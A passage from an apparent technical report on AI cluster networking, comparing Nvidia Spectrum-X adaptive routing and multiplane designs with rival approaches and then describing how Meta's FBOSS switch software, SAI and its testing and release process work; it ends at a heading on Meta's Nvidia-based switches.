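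Counting packets is harder in a real cluster, where some links are always out of service. If one flow can use three spines and another can use four, the second sends most of its packets through the spine it has to itself, even when all the links in use are healthy. Krebs and colleagues solved this by having each leaf give one flow at a time top priority, so that its packets spread as if it were the only flow. Their detector is a research prototype built on Intel switches, not a feature of Spectrum-X.

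### Nvidia's single-plane tests

Khashab and colleagues tested adaptive routing on two clusters, each with only one network plane. The first had 1,024 Hopper GPUs in 128 servers and three layers of switches. The second had 144 Blackwell GPUs in 36 servers and two layers of switches. For comparison, they used standard Ethernet with ECMP and DCQCN.

The bandwidth test on 64 Hopper servers used GPU pairs whose traffic all had to cross a spine, the hardest case for load balancing. The latency test held both networks to 300 gigabits per second, the rate the median pair on standard Ethernet could sustain. The all-to-all tests ran one operation by itself, then one on 16 servers while 48 others ran another. The DeepSeek-V3 training runs used 16 Blackwell servers scattered at random through the cluster.

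| Test | Standard Ethernet | Spectrum-X | Advantage of Spectrum-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth between pairs of GPUs | Median 300 Gb/s, lowest 25 | 377 Gb/s for the slowest 1% of pairs | At least 1.26 times the median |
| Delay of the slowest 1% of packets | Median pair 13 µs, worst 22 | Median pair 8–9 µs | About 1.5 times |
| All-to-all, alone | 43 GB/s | 49.3 GB/s | 1.15 times |
| All-to-all, with competing traffic | Under 11 GB/s | Almost no loss | More than 4 times |
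| DeepSeek-V3 training step, alone | 735 ms | 667 ms | 1.10 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 training step, with competing traffic | 1.18 s | 668 ms | 1.77 times |

The advantage in training is modest when a job has the network to itself, because computation takes up much of each step. Competing traffic changes the result far more than anything else in the table. How much that traffic matters depends on how a company runs its clusters. McClure and colleagues note that operators often run the largest AI jobs in isolation. Even then, separate collectives within one job can interfere with each other.

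To test resilience, the engineers disabled 10% of the links between leaves and spines in a network of 60 Hopper servers. Bandwidth for the slowest 1% of pairs fell by 11%, from 378 to 335 gigabits per second, and the delay of the slowest packets rose by 7%. Performance fell roughly in line with capacity, which is about as well as any routing method could do. But the engineers disabled the links permanently, so the test did not measure performance in the moments before new weights take effect.

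The steady DeepSeek result came from adaptive routing and Nvidia's congestion control. Nvidia's developer blog partly credits isolating congestion "per plane", but the cluster had only one plane. The correction matters for a buyer such as Meta that may want the switch chip without the rest of the platform, but the tests do not separate the contributions of the switch and the card.

Nvidia claims more broadly, in its post on Spectrum-6, that Spectrum-X delivers up to 1.6 times the "AI networking performance" of off-the-shelf Ethernet and reaches up to 95% network efficiency in deployments of more than 100,000 GPUs. The post does not describe a test, define "performance" or identify the other equipment. The results in the table range from 1.10 to more than 4, and an earlier Nvidia post reported over four times the effective bandwidth on its Israel-1 cluster. Given that range, 1.6 is plausible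 for some workload but can't be used to predict what a particular customer would gain.

### Comparisons with rival equipment

Nvidia tested Spectrum-X against plain ECMP, which the company's main rivals no longer recommend for AI. Cisco and Broadcom chips can also choose paths based on congestion, and the Ultra Ethernet standard, which Nvidia's competitors helped write, has network cards spray packets across multiple paths. Nvidia's results don't show how Spectrum-X compares with these methods.

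There are fewer independent measurements of Spectrum-X than there appear to be. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1 Training* (December 2024) found Spectrum-X close to InfiniBand in all-reduce tests, but the Spectrum-X data came from Nvidia's own cluster, Israel-1. Cisco's *Uncompromised Ethernet Performance and Benchmarking for AI/ML Fabric* later reported that Cisco's Silicon One switches roughly matched Spectrum-X in all-reduce on 128 GPUs. Cisco took the Nvidia figures from SemiAnalysis and acknowledged that it did not know how those tests were run.

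DriveNets, which sells a network built on Broadcom chips, used the same source in *Ethernet beats InfiniBand in production. See the numbers* (Haim, 2026). It listed all-reduce speeds for 256 MB messages of 291 GB/s for its own system, 260 GB/s for Spectrum-X and 165 GB/s for "traditional Ethernet". The last two figures probably don't confirm Nvidia's claim, even though their ratio is about 1.6. The ordinary Ethernet system in SemiAnalysis's comparison connected AMD GPUs running AMD's software, so the gap may have as much to do with the computers as with the network. DriveNets' own lead is equally uncertain, because it compared new measurements on H200 GPUs with someone else's older ones.

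McClure and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of routing methods, because they simulated every method on the same 128-machine network with the same congestion control. The work is not fully independent, because two of them have ties to Nvidia and one of those two, Mark Silberstein, also worked on the Spectrum-X paper. Even so, their results do little to favor Nvidia's design. Every form of packet spraying clearly beat ECMP, and without failures the forms barely differed. In all-to-all traffic they all came within 1% of the best possible time, even those that ignored congestion. The switch-based method did beat the card-based one in a test with paired traffic and very small buffers. Overall, most of the improvement over ECMP seems to come from spreading packets at all, and comparatively little from reading the queues.

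The follow-up paper identified a problem that faster readings could not fix. A leaf may load all its uplinks equally and still send most of the packets for one destination through the same spine. If other leaves use that spine too, their packets collide on its only link down to the destination. In a simulated network of 432 machines at full load, the method modeled on Spectrum-X used less than 95% of the capacity. McClure and colleagues reached about 99% with their own method, Ofan, in which the switch rotates through its uplinks separately for each group of destinations. Nvidia measured 98% on a different pattern of traffic. The simulation used random pairs, 1 MB messages and no congestion control, so it does not contradict Nvidia's figure, but it does suggest that the figure depends on the traffic pattern.

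If spraying from the network card works about as well, an operator can get most of the benefit without depending on one maker's switches. OpenAI sprays from the card even where it uses Nvidia's switch chips. In the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, some of the switches contain Spectrum-4 or Spectrum-5, but the network card writes each packet's whole route into its address. The switch follows that route instead of choosing one through adaptive routing.

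## How network cards spread traffic over several parallel networks

Adaptive routing picks a path within one network. In the version of Spectrum-X for Blackwell Ultra GPUs, each network card connects to four parallel networks, called planes. The planes have no links between them, so a packet stays in the plane it enters until it reaches its destination. As a result, only the network card, not the switches, can balance the load among planes.

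### Why slower links make a larger network

*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), a paper on the networks that future models will need, explains that an 800-gigabit link is a bundle of eight 100-gigabit lanes that share a cable. A network card can run the lanes as one port or as several slower ones. Nvidia's multiplane design uses four 200-gigabit ports, each connected to a leaf switch in a different plane. Each plane has its own leaf and spine switches.

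The card's total speed stays the same. The gain comes from the switches, because a chip that handles 102.4 terabits per second can serve either 128 ports at 800 gigabits or 512 ports at 200. A two-tier network built like the earlier 2,048-GPU example can have as many leaves as a switch has ports, k, with k/2 cards on each leaf. The largest possible network therefore has

$$k \times \frac{k}{2} = \frac{k^2}{2} \text{ cards.}$$

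For the two ways of dividing the chip's capacity, this gives

$$\frac{128^2}{2} = 8{,}192 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{512^2}{2} = 131{,}072.$$

Splitting each link in four lets the network connect sixteen times as many GPUs. OpenAI connects the same number, 131,072, with older 51.2-terabit switches by splitting each link in eight.

Networks with planes need fewer switches when they avoid a third tier. Connecting 131,072 GPUs through 800-gigabit ports would take 5,120 switches in three tiers, with 2,048 leaves, 2,048 in the middle and 1,024 at the top. Four planes at full size connect as many GPUs with 3,072 switches, since each plane has 512 leaves and 256 spines. That is one switch for about 43 GPUs, the same ratio as in the 8,192-GPU network, so planes don't reduce the number of switches per GPU in a two-tier network.

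Nvidia bases its claim that multiplane networks need 1.7 times fewer switches on that ratio of 5,120 to 3,072. Araujo and colleagues describe the same saving as needing three-fifths as many switches. The saving is calculated from the network's geometry rather than measured, so another maker's switches with the same number of ports would save just as much.

Nvidia has also advertised a 64-fold gain in size, from 8,000 GPUs to 512,000, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The gain is eight squared because it assumes newer 1.6-terabit cards split into eight links. Both totals include four rails, which are separate networks for GPUs in different positions within a rack. GPUs can exchange data directly over the scale-out network only within a rail, which holds 131,072 of the 512,000 GPUs by the formula above. To reach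 another rail, a GPU must use the scale-up network in its own rack or the destination's.

### Fewer switches on the way

A packet passes through at most three switches in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier network. Araujo and colleagues measured the delay from extra switches on a cluster with Nvidia's ConnectX-8 cards and Spectrum-5 switches. A tiny message took 5.09 microseconds between cards on the same leaf and 6.54 microseconds through a spine. The two extra switches added about 1.5 microseconds, and a third tier would presumably add about as much again. In the earlier example, where an all-reduce among 1,024 GPUs takes 2,046 rounds, the third tier would add at most 3 milliseconds to 0.32 seconds. The delay matters more for small exchanges, where sending the data takes only a few microseconds.

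Planes also reduce the capacity lost when a link fails. With 51.2-terabit switches, a machine loses about 3% of its capacity when one link between a leaf and a spine fails in a single 800-gigabit network, but only 0.4% if the network has eight planes. The difference is larger when the failed link is the card's own. A card with only one link loses its connection, while a card with four keeps three-quarters of its bandwidth.

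The four links aren't fully independent, though, because in OpenAI's clusters they share one optical transceiver on the card. If it fails, all four links go down and the connections fail. Araujo and colleagues report that this happens in large training jobs, but rarely.

### More fibers to sort

The design makes cabling more complicated, since every card needs a path to several switches. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) estimates the equipment needed for 65,536 cards at 1.6 terabits per second. A conventional three-tier network would need 5,120 switches and about 393,000 optical modules. An eight-plane network would need only 3,072 switches but about 2.1 million modules, each an eighth as fast.

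The estimated cost still fell by half, from $10,323 per card to $5,075. Part of that saving comes from Wang and colleagues' assumption that a 200-gigabit module costs $100 and a 1.6-terabit module costs $1,200, which makes eight slow modules a third cheaper than one fast one. If both cost the same per gigabit, the saving would be about 35%.

Operators can avoid most of the extra modules by keeping one fast module on the card and separating its fibers afterward. Nvidia does this with shuffle boxes, passive optical devices that send each fiber from a card to the correct plane. Its SN6800 switch has the shuffle built in. According to Nvidia, the switch contains four switch chips and offers 2,048 ports of 200 gigabits per second. *I've Got 99 Problems* outlined a similar switch in 2024, with four chips behind one set of ports.

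This makes the cables easier to lay, but the links are still there, and each can fail. Khashab and colleagues describe the network as perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly, partly because dust on a construction site can spoil optical connectors.

### The trouble with dividing traffic evenly

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, used parallel networks, or planes, before its network cards could divide traffic among them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes servers with eight GPUs and eight cards, each card on its own plane. Data had to move to a different card inside the server before it could reach a GPU on another plane. DeepSeek wanted a single card with several ports that software could treat as one connection, but its ConnectX-7 cards could not do this.

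The ConnectX-8 network card can spread traffic over several parallel networks. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) shows that the card contains a small Ethernet switch with up to eight ports. Applications and collective libraries see one network device and need no changes.

The collective library can also divide the traffic in software by assigning each message to a plane, but the division is coarse because it moves whole messages. A card can instead send packets to each plane in turn, which works well until one plane slows down. Suppose a card has four planes of 200 gigabits per second, and congestion or broken links cut one of them to 100. If every plane must carry the same amount, the card can send only 400 gigabits per second, although the planes could carry 700 in total.

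Nvidia's developer blog gives a milder example, in which one of eight planes loses 20% of its links between switches. A card that splits traffic equally can then use only 80% of each plane's capacity. A card that adjusts to each plane can use 97.5% of the total capacity, about 1.2 times as much, which matches the advantage Nvidia claims.

OpenAI and Microsoft nevertheless chose to have MRC divide traffic equally among the planes, except that it stops using a plane when a card's link to it fails. Araujo and colleagues worried that senders reacting separately to mild congestion would shift their traffic onto the same plane and create a new bottleneck at the destination. They acknowledge that a plane with enough broken links would slow all the others. They have not seen this happen in production, so Nvidia's example may be uncommon in a well-maintained cluster. Even loads also make faults easier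 to find, as they do with adaptive routing.

### How the card chooses a plane

At 800 gigabits per second, a card sends a 4 KB packet about every 41 nanoseconds. Nvidia's cards choose a plane for each packet in two steps:

1. The card rules out planes that have failed and planes that are too congested on the way to this packet's destination. To judge congestion, it compares its current sending rate with the rate that it has calculated each plane can take.
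2. Among the remaining planes, it picks the one with the shortest queue at its own port.

Suppose the card is sending at 150 gigabits per second and has set limits of 200 for planes A and B and 90 for plane C. Plane D has failed. The card rules out C and D. If six packets are waiting at the port to A and two at the port to B, the card sends the next packet to B.

The order of the steps matters. The card has been sending little traffic to plane C, so that plane might have the shortest queue. A card that chose planes only by the queues at its own ports would then send more packets to the congested plane. The limits are specific to each destination, so the card may still use plane C for packets to another GPU.

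### Setting a limit for each plane

The limits come from Nvidia's congestion control. The card keeps four records for each destination, one per plane, and all its connections to that destination share them. It sends small probes through each plane and times the round trip. Longer times mean packets are waiting somewhere. The card adjusts its sending rate to keep the round trip near a target that changes with conditions. Khashab and colleagues did not publish the exact rules.

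The switches provide another signal by marking packets when queues build up, as they do for DCQCN. But according to Khashab and colleagues, DCQCN and other conventional methods often handle the short bursts of a collective badly, either slowing the senders so much that they don't recover before the exchange ends or reacting too late.

Separate records for each plane let the card distinguish two problems that need different responses. If one plane has lost some of its links, round trips lengthen and marks appear on that plane only, so the card lowers the limit there and sends more through the other three. If too many GPUs are sending to the same receiver, all four planes slow down together. Moving traffic to another plane would not help, so the card reduces its total rate.

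The probes also show when a receiver cannot move data into its GPU fast enough. Packets then pile up in the receiving card, and the sender slows down, ideally before PFC pauses other traffic.

Nvidia keeps this system separate from adaptive routing because the card reacts much more slowly than the switch. A round trip takes 5 to 10 microseconds, according to Burstein. If a burst fills one port for 2 microseconds, the switch sends the next packets through other ports, and the queue may be gone before the card can detect it. If the card reacted anyway, it might slow down on every plane or stop using a healthy one. To avoid this, Nvidia sets the switches to mark packets only when a queue grows beyond what adaptive routing normally allows, so a mark means the switch has run out of good alternatives.

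Khashab and colleagues tested the separation against a method that uses a single value in each packet to choose both the packet's plane and its path within that plane. They ran four all-to-all operations at once on 32 servers. Nvidia's design reached about 92 GB/s, while the combined method varied between 55 and 80 GB/s for messages larger than 256 MB.

MRC also combines the two choices in one value, but it doesn't necessarily perform this badly. Araujo and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, measured up to 92 GB/s with MRC on 42,000 GPUs with ConnectX-8 cards. Their test was easier, since each machine exchanged data with only one neighbor. Still, the instability Nvidia found may have come from its own version of the combined method.

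### Recovery from a broken link

Nvidia measured its multiplane design on 1,152 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in 288 servers, with four planes and ConnectX-8 cards. By then it had installed Spectrum-X in clusters with more than a million GPUs altogether, but the paper doesn't say how many of those use the multiplane design.

A card detects a failure of its own link directly. It treats a link at the other end as failed when several probes in a row go unanswered. In one test, the engineers broke one of a card's links while the card was sending at full speed. Throughput first fell to zero because every connection had packets on the failed plane and had to resend them. In less than 3 milliseconds (2.68, according to Nvidia's blog), the card was sending at three-quarters of its original speed through the other planes.

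When software divided the traffic instead, recovery took 1.08 seconds, about 400 times as long. The comparison is approximate because the engineers tested the software with a different benchmark. With only one plane, the connection crashed.

ServeTheHome's report from the Hot Chips conference is less favorable, giving 2.68 milliseconds as the time to detect a fault and 100 milliseconds for recovery. The report may describe a different test, since it also says that 90% of the bandwidth remained, which isn't possible for a card that has lost one of four planes. Until Nvidia explains the difference, the 3-millisecond figure is best read as a result for one broken card link under simple traffic.

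MRC takes much longer on the same model of card. In OpenAI's production clusters, a card typically takes a few seconds to recover fully after losing a link, because it has to replace paths for many connections. Jobs usually survive the delay, but faster recovery saves GPU time.

The time it saves depends on how often links fail. Khashab and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 64 servers, where a normal step took 2.95 seconds. They broke a link between a card and a leaf switch twice in succession. The job moved to three planes within one step and ran less than 5% slower until the link returned. Three link failures between a leaf switch and a spine switch had almost no effect.

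In that job, even the software's 1.08-second pause would have lengthened a single step by just over a third. But larger clusters have more failures. If card links failed ten times a minute and each failure stopped the whole job, 1.08-second pauses would waste 18% of the time, compared with about 0.04% for 2.68-millisecond pauses.

Nvidia has only simulated recovery at the largest scale. The model had 256,000 GPUs on four planes, running 1,024 collectives with 256 participants each. Until a card recovered, the simulator dropped everything it sent through the broken link. The engineers then varied the recovery time and recorded how long the slowest 1% of collectives took:

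| Simulated recovery time | Slowdown compared with no failures |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 ms | 20% |
| 100 ms | 53% |
| 300 ms | 260% |

The 20% comes from the lost bandwidth, which no recovery method can restore while the link is down. So in this model, recovery in 3 milliseconds is no better than recovery in 10. But if the 100 milliseconds reported from Hot Chips applied to a cluster like this one, much of the advantage would disappear.

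The simulation also models an unusually bad period. Khashab and colleagues took the failure rate from real clusters, but acknowledge that they saw such a high rate only a small fraction of the time. For most of a training run, slow recovery would do considerably less harm than in the simulation.

### Uneven planes and short messages

The best evidence for separate limits comes from a test on real hardware. The engineers used three groups of leaf switches, with 16 cards per group. In two of the groups, they removed three-quarters of the uplinks from one plane. Half the cards ran the test while the other half generated competing traffic. In each of those two groups, the three intact planes could still carry 9,600 gigabits per second, and the eight cards under test needed at most 6,400.

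For comparison, the engineers changed the cards to use one limit for all four planes together. With 4 GB messages, the speeds were:

| Traffic | Even planes | Uneven planes, one shared limit | Uneven planes, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group sending to the other two | 94.5 GB/s | 47.3 GB/s | 93.7 GB/s |
| All-to-all | 92.2 GB/s | 55.9 GB/s | 89.0 GB/s |

With the shared limit, congestion on one plane slowed traffic on the other three. A separate limit for each plane nearly eliminated this slowdown. Separate limits made no difference when the planes were even, so they help only when something has gone wrong or other traffic has loaded the planes unequally.

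The method works less well for short messages. A card has to exchange several probes before it can detect that a plane is congested, and a small transfer may be over by then. At about 94 GB/s, 4 MB takes 43 microseconds, or roughly four to eight round trips. Below 4 MB, Nvidia's design fell to as little as 85% of its normal speed when one group sent to the others, and 75% in all-to-all traffic. From 32 MB upward, which takes about 335 microseconds, it kept more than 97% of its normal speed when one group sent to the others and more than 90% in all-to-all.

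Steady competing traffic made the problem worse, because between bursts the cards lost the information they had gathered and had to start again. This is a limitation for inference, because the cards often react too late for its exchanges of a few megabytes. Large training exchanges mostly avoid this problem.

### What comes with the card

Plane selection, the limits for each plane and recovery from a failed card link all depend on Nvidia's network cards. A company that buys only the switches can still build a large two-tier network with several planes, but it needs other cards to divide the traffic among them.

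Araujo and colleagues used AMD network cards and Broadcom switches to run MRC over four planes. In MetaRoCE, which Meta (2026) also tested on AMD cards, the card chooses the plane and limits the data in flight on each path. Engineers presented results from Meta's own multiplane fabric at @Scale's *Networking 2026* (2026).

Nvidia's cards don't require Nvidia's switches either. OpenAI's cluster of GB200 machines combines ConnectX-8 cards with both Spectrum-4 and Broadcom switches. But the cluster uses MRC, so its results don't show how well Nvidia's own plane selection would work with Broadcom's chips.

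## How FBOSS runs a switch

FBOSS fills in the forwarding tables on most of Meta's data center switches. Meta, then called Facebook, began writing it around 2013, and the paper *FBOSS* (Choi, Burkov and colleagues, 2018) describes its first five years.

### Why Facebook wrote its own software

Switches traditionally come with the maker's software, which includes every feature that any customer has requested because it has to serve them all. Facebook used only a few of those features, so the rest just added code, bugs and security holes.

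Facebook also had to wait for features it wanted, because switch makers gave priority to what most customers requested. For example, Facebook's engineers quickly wrote their own detailed monitoring of IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, and the maker's version arrived more than four years later. In a talk summarized in USENIX's *Disaggregating the Network*, Facebook likewise attributed the project to its dependence on other companies' timelines for new features and bug fixes.

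Writing its own switch software became practical for Facebook when chip makers began selling switch chips on the open market and manufacturers began selling switches without software. Engineers call this separation of hardware from software disaggregation. It lets a buyer get the chip, the box and the operating system from different sources and, in principle, replace one without replacing the others. Facebook designed a switch called Wedge and wrote FBOSS to run on it.

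Standards for controlling switches from outside, such as OpenFlow, already existed. Choi and colleagues rejected them because such standards added a layer on top of the switch maker's software instead of replacing it, so Facebook would still have needed the maker's help to change anything beneath that layer.

The engineers decided to run a switch like any other server, with the same version of Linux and the same tools. They put FBOSS into service early, without many features that network engineers consider essential, and fixed whatever broke. They estimated that this took about a tenth of the usual labor. The number of switches running FBOSS grew more than thirtyfold in two years. By January 2018, the program had 115,898 lines of code.

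### The programs on the switch

FBOSS's central program, the agent, controls the switch chip. Separate routing programs work out routes by exchanging messages with neighboring switches, then pass the results to the agent. Meta uses BGP for most routing policy and its own Open/R for connections within a routing domain. *Running BGP in Data Centers at Scale*, a paper from Facebook, explains that BGP was attractive partly because many manufacturers support it and network engineers already know it.

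Other programs manage the rest of the hardware. Meta's *FBOSS SW Architecture* lists services for optical transceivers, sensors, fans and indicator lights. These services share information through a database on the switch called FSDB. For example, the sensor service publishes temperatures there, and the fan service reads them to adjust the fan speed.

The transceiver service was originally part of the agent, so engineers had to restart the agent whenever they changed the service. Facebook later made the service a separate program. In 2018 the engineers planned to divide the agent further by moving out functions such as the protocols that discover neighboring devices. According to Meta's *FBOSS Agent Software Architecture*, those protocols are still in the main agent, but the part that programs the chip can run as a separate process. A switch with several chips can have one such process for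 each chip.

### Configuration from the center

Each switch also needs a configuration, which sets its addresses, port speeds and BGP neighbors. Meta generates these configurations centrally with a system called Matryoshka (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026). Engineers write a specification of the network they want, including its layers, links and routing rules. Matryoshka determines which ports connect to each other, assigns the addresses and writes a configuration for every switch in a vendor-neutral format. Another program then translates each configuration for FBOSS.

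Matryoshka generates configurations from scratch every time, so the same specification always produces the same result. This makes errors easier to trace, but a bug in Matryoshka could affect every data center at once. According to conference slides by Cai and colleagues, Meta runs 800 to 2,000 of these operations a week, and 95.4% pass validation. At that rate, 37 to 92 a week fail before their configurations reach any switch.

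Public figures for the fleet's size are rough. @Scale's *Safe Change Management in Meta Data Centers* (2024) puts it at "hundreds of thousands of network devices". By 2026 Matryoshka had designed nearly 900 data center networks, and a single building can have thousands of switches. Most of these run FBOSS, although Meta uses other makers' systems for specialized jobs such as management and security. Sunkad and Baldonado reported in October 2026 that Meta had also used FBOSS to build regional backbones, the longer-distance networks between sites.

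### One route change, step by step

In the 2,048-GPU network described earlier, each leaf switch reaches every other leaf through 32 spines. If the cable between spine 7 and leaf B fails, leaf A must stop sending packets for leaf B through spine 7.

1. Spine 7 sends a BGP message that withdraws its route to the addresses behind leaf B. The BGP program on leaf A now has 31 spines for those addresses instead of 32.
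2. The BGP program sends the new list to the FBOSS agent through Thrift, the system that Meta's programs use to call one another.
3. The agent updates its routing table and creates a new version of the switch state, a tree that records everything FBOSS has set up on the switch. It copies only the branch that changed and leaves the old version intact.
4. The agent passes the difference between the two versions to the part that programs the chip.
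5. That part turns the difference into SAI commands. The chip maker's software carries them out, and the chip begins sending B's packets through the other 31 spines.
6. The agent publishes the new state to FSDB, where programs on the switch and central monitors can read it.

Keeping the old version lets other parts of the agent continue reading it while the new one is being built. Engineers can also trace how the state changed, and the agent can restore the state after a restart. But each change takes more processing than overwriting one entry.

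After the change, a central monitor can check that leaf A still has enough paths to leaf B. However, the published state is the agent's record, which may differ from what is in the chip. *Netcastle* (Sherwood, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Meta's network test lab, describes a timing bug that left the chip with a rule to discard certain packets. The control software had no record of the rule. The engineers found the bug because packets went missing in a test, and they thought it would have been almost impossible to reproduce in production.

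The order of the steps also matters. Before maintenance, Meta drains a switch by moving traffic away from it. In one lab test, neighboring switches deleted their routes before sending the BGP messages that would have stopped the spine from using those routes. The spine therefore kept sending packets to the neighbors, which sent them back. The network lost packets for 300 milliseconds, ten times Meta's limit. Since Meta drains switches hundreds of times a day, the bug could have caused many short, hard-to-trace interruptions.

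### What SAI hides

In step 5, FBOSS has to change the chip's route to leaf B. If the addresses behind B are 10.0.2.0/24, a simplified version of the SAI command is:

```
set_route_entry_attribute(
    route: 10.0.2.0/24,
    SAI_ROUTE_ENTRY_ATTR_NEXT_HOP_ID: group of 31 spines
)
```

FBOSS can send this command to a Broadcom, Cisco or Nvidia chip without specifying which of the chip's memories holds the route or how the chip stores a group of ports. The chip maker's SAI software translates the command for the maker's software development kit (SDK), the code that controls the chip directly.

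Before the move to SAI, FBOSS called the SDK directly. It had an internal layer that kept most of its code independent of the chip, and by 2018 engineers had adapted it to two chip families. One version of the layer that Choi and colleagues cited was for a switch from Mellanox, from which Nvidia later acquired its Spectrum chips. But someone had to write and maintain a version for each maker's SDK. With SAI, the chip maker does most of this work.

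Microsoft introduced SAI in 2015 and gave it to the Open Compute Project a year later, according to The Next Platform's *Getting Meta*. Meta announced in *OCP Summit 2021* (2021) that FBOSS was using it at scale. By then Meta had two versions of the same rack switch in service, the Wedge 400 with a Broadcom chip and the Wedge 400C with one from Cisco, its newest chip supplier. To move FBOSS to SAI, Meta had to reproduce everything the old version did in production, then gradually replace it on switches already carrying traffic, and it had to maintain both versions for a time.

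Later generations followed the same pattern. Meta (2024) said it would run FBOSS on its Broadcom-based Minipack3 and Cisco's 8501 switch. Meta added the Nvidia-based Minipack3N a year later.

SAI can't remove the differences between chips, though. If a chip has no room for another group of ports, the command to add one fails. If the chip maker's software has a bug, the same command can work on one chip and not on another. Sherwood and colleagues report that bugs often affect a single feature on one type of switch with one version of the SDK.

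FBOSS still depends on software that only the chip's maker can supply. *Agent Development*, Meta's guide to adding a new chip, says a Broadcom chip needs particular versions of both the SAI software and Broadcom's native SDK, and tells developers to contact Broadcom for the right release. Meta's engineers may also have to add the chip to the agent's code.

SAI also limits Meta's use of new features, because FBOSS can control a feature through SAI only if SAI has a command for it and the chip's maker has implemented that command. Meta needed additions to SAI to support its generative AI clusters, according to OCP's *Evolving FBOSS to Support Generative AI Network Workloads* (2025). SAI makes it much easier to add a supplier, but Meta still has to test each chip and sometimes wait for its maker to implement a command.

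### Restarting without stopping traffic

Meta updates FBOSS often, and in 2018 even a configuration change required restarting the agent. Each rack usually had only one switch, so a restart that stopped traffic would have cut off every server in the rack.

Meta avoids this with warm boot. The agent stops, but the chip keeps its tables and goes on forwarding packets. When the new agent starts, it restores the saved state and takes control of the chip without erasing the tables. In a cold boot, the chip starts with empty memory.

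Neighboring switches normally treat a lost BGP connection to a switch as a failure and remove their routes through it. A BGP feature called graceful restart makes them wait for a set time first, so the agent has to be running again before that time runs out.

Facebook once missed this deadline because of code it had reused from its servers. A security library sometimes took too long to finish its work during a restart, which caused outages on a small fraction of switches. The delay would have done little harm on an ordinary server, and Facebook's monitors were not designed to detect it.

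### What went wrong in the early years

Over one month, faulty software caused about 60% of Facebook's switch outages. An earlier study of data center devices had put the figure at around 51%, so these figures are not evidence that FBOSS made software failures less common. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that rapid releases made whole-switch outages more frequent than in conventional networks. They accepted this because Facebook's services could usually keep running elsewhere when a switch failed, though AI training tolerates such failures less well.

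The worst failures they describe spread from switch to switch. Rack switches in groups of 16 provided backup routes for one another. When one failed, FBOSS did not correctly remove the failed routes, and packets bounced between the backup switches and the layer above. Each packet could bounce 255 times before it expired. The chips then sent the expired packets to the switches' small processors, which had to generate an error message for each one.

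The processors fell too far behind to handle BGP messages on time. Neighbors dropped their connections, which made the routing worse, and some clusters did not recover on their own. Facebook had left out control plane policing, a common feature that limits how many packets reach the processor. The engineers added it along with other fixes, and the network then survived several switch failures. Elsewhere, the paper presents the quick addition of this feature as a success of the engineers' method, but leaving it out had contributed to the outages.

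Treating switches as servers caused another problem. Facebook first managed FBOSS with the same scheduler as its other programs, but that scheduler needed a working network to start, and the switch could not provide one until the scheduler had started FBOSS. Facebook had to write a separate scheduler for FBOSS.

Controlling the software helped Facebook when another company's switch had a bug. Under certain conditions, the switch received its own message back, treated this as a sign that another device had the same address, and disabled the connection. Facebook quickly changed FBOSS to avoid triggering the bug. The switch's maker responded by recommending that other makers add an extension to their software.

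### Testing and release

In 2018, Facebook tested every change to the FBOSS code on one or two production switches of each type. Once a day, it installed the latest passing version on 10 to 20 switches of each type to catch slower problems such as memory leaks. About once a month, an engineer released the software to the whole fleet over roughly a day. The release stopped if more than about 0.5% of all switches failed.

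Meta has since moved much of the risk into a lab. Netcastle has more than 500 racks and runs about 500,000 network tests a day. Sherwood and colleagues calculate the number of tests needed to check one FBOSS change fully:

$$6 \text{ switch types} \times 3 \text{ SDK versions} \times 2 \text{ boot modes} \times 800 \text{ features} = 28{,}800.$$

Going from five switch types to six added 4,800 tests, so each additional type creates lasting testing work even when SAI makes it easy to connect. Meta tried testing fewer combinations but missed bugs. It now runs faster tests while developers wait and more complete ones later.

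Most feature tests need only one switch. Engineers set its ports to loop packets back into the chip, then check what happens to them. This setup replaced one that used separate servers and produced too many false alarms. About 800 of these tests run on each combination of chip and SDK whenever a developer submits code, and they finish in about an hour.

When experienced engineers once redesigned the agent's routing table, lab tests showed that several functions, including traffic engineering, no longer worked. Before the tests existed, mistakes this serious might have reached production.

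By 2024 Meta was updating FBOSS across its data centers every two weeks, about twice as often as in 2018. It releases each version in phases, grouping switches by role and hardware, and each phase has its own failure limit. With a limit of 5%, the example @Scale gives, a release would stop after just over 100 failures in a phase with 2,000 switches. The old limit of 0.5% of the fleet would allow about 1,000 failures in a fleet of 200,000.

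Meta also compares each switch before and after the update. The check fails if a route or BGP connection has disappeared, even if the new software appears to be running normally. Meta keeps monitoring switches that pass in case a problem develops later. Before changing routing policy, Meta tests the change on an emulated copy of the network to look for loops and unreachable racks.

### FBOSS and SONiC

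SONiC (Software for Open Networking in the Cloud) is the closest alternative to FBOSS. Microsoft created it about ten years ago for its own data centers and transferred it to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Both systems are open source, run on Linux and use SAI. Some switches can run either one, including the 7388X5 that Arista developed with Meta.

The main difference between SONiC and FBOSS is that SONiC is a complete Linux system that a company can install on a switch, while FBOSS runs on the same Linux as Meta's servers and relies heavily on Meta's internal tools. Choi and colleagues warned that their design might not suit other data centers. Anyone can download the FBOSS code, but another company would have to replace Matryoshka and much of the release system to run it as Meta does.

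SONiC is used much more widely than FBOSS. Weinberg (2026), in *AI networks drive SONiC boom*, cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that 2,500 organizations use SONiC in production, about a third of them ordinary enterprises. Arista, Cisco, Dell and Nvidia all support it on their switches. A chip maker that supports SONiC can sell to thousands of customers, whereas FBOSS is worth supporting mainly because Meta buys so many switches.

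## The Meta switches built on Nvidia chips

Meta has described two switches with Nvidia chips. The Minipack3N, introduced in October 2025, uses the Spectrum-4 chip. IceCube followed a year later in two versions, one with a Spectrum-6 and the other with a Broadcom chip. All of them run FBOSS.

### The Minipack3N and its Broadcom twin

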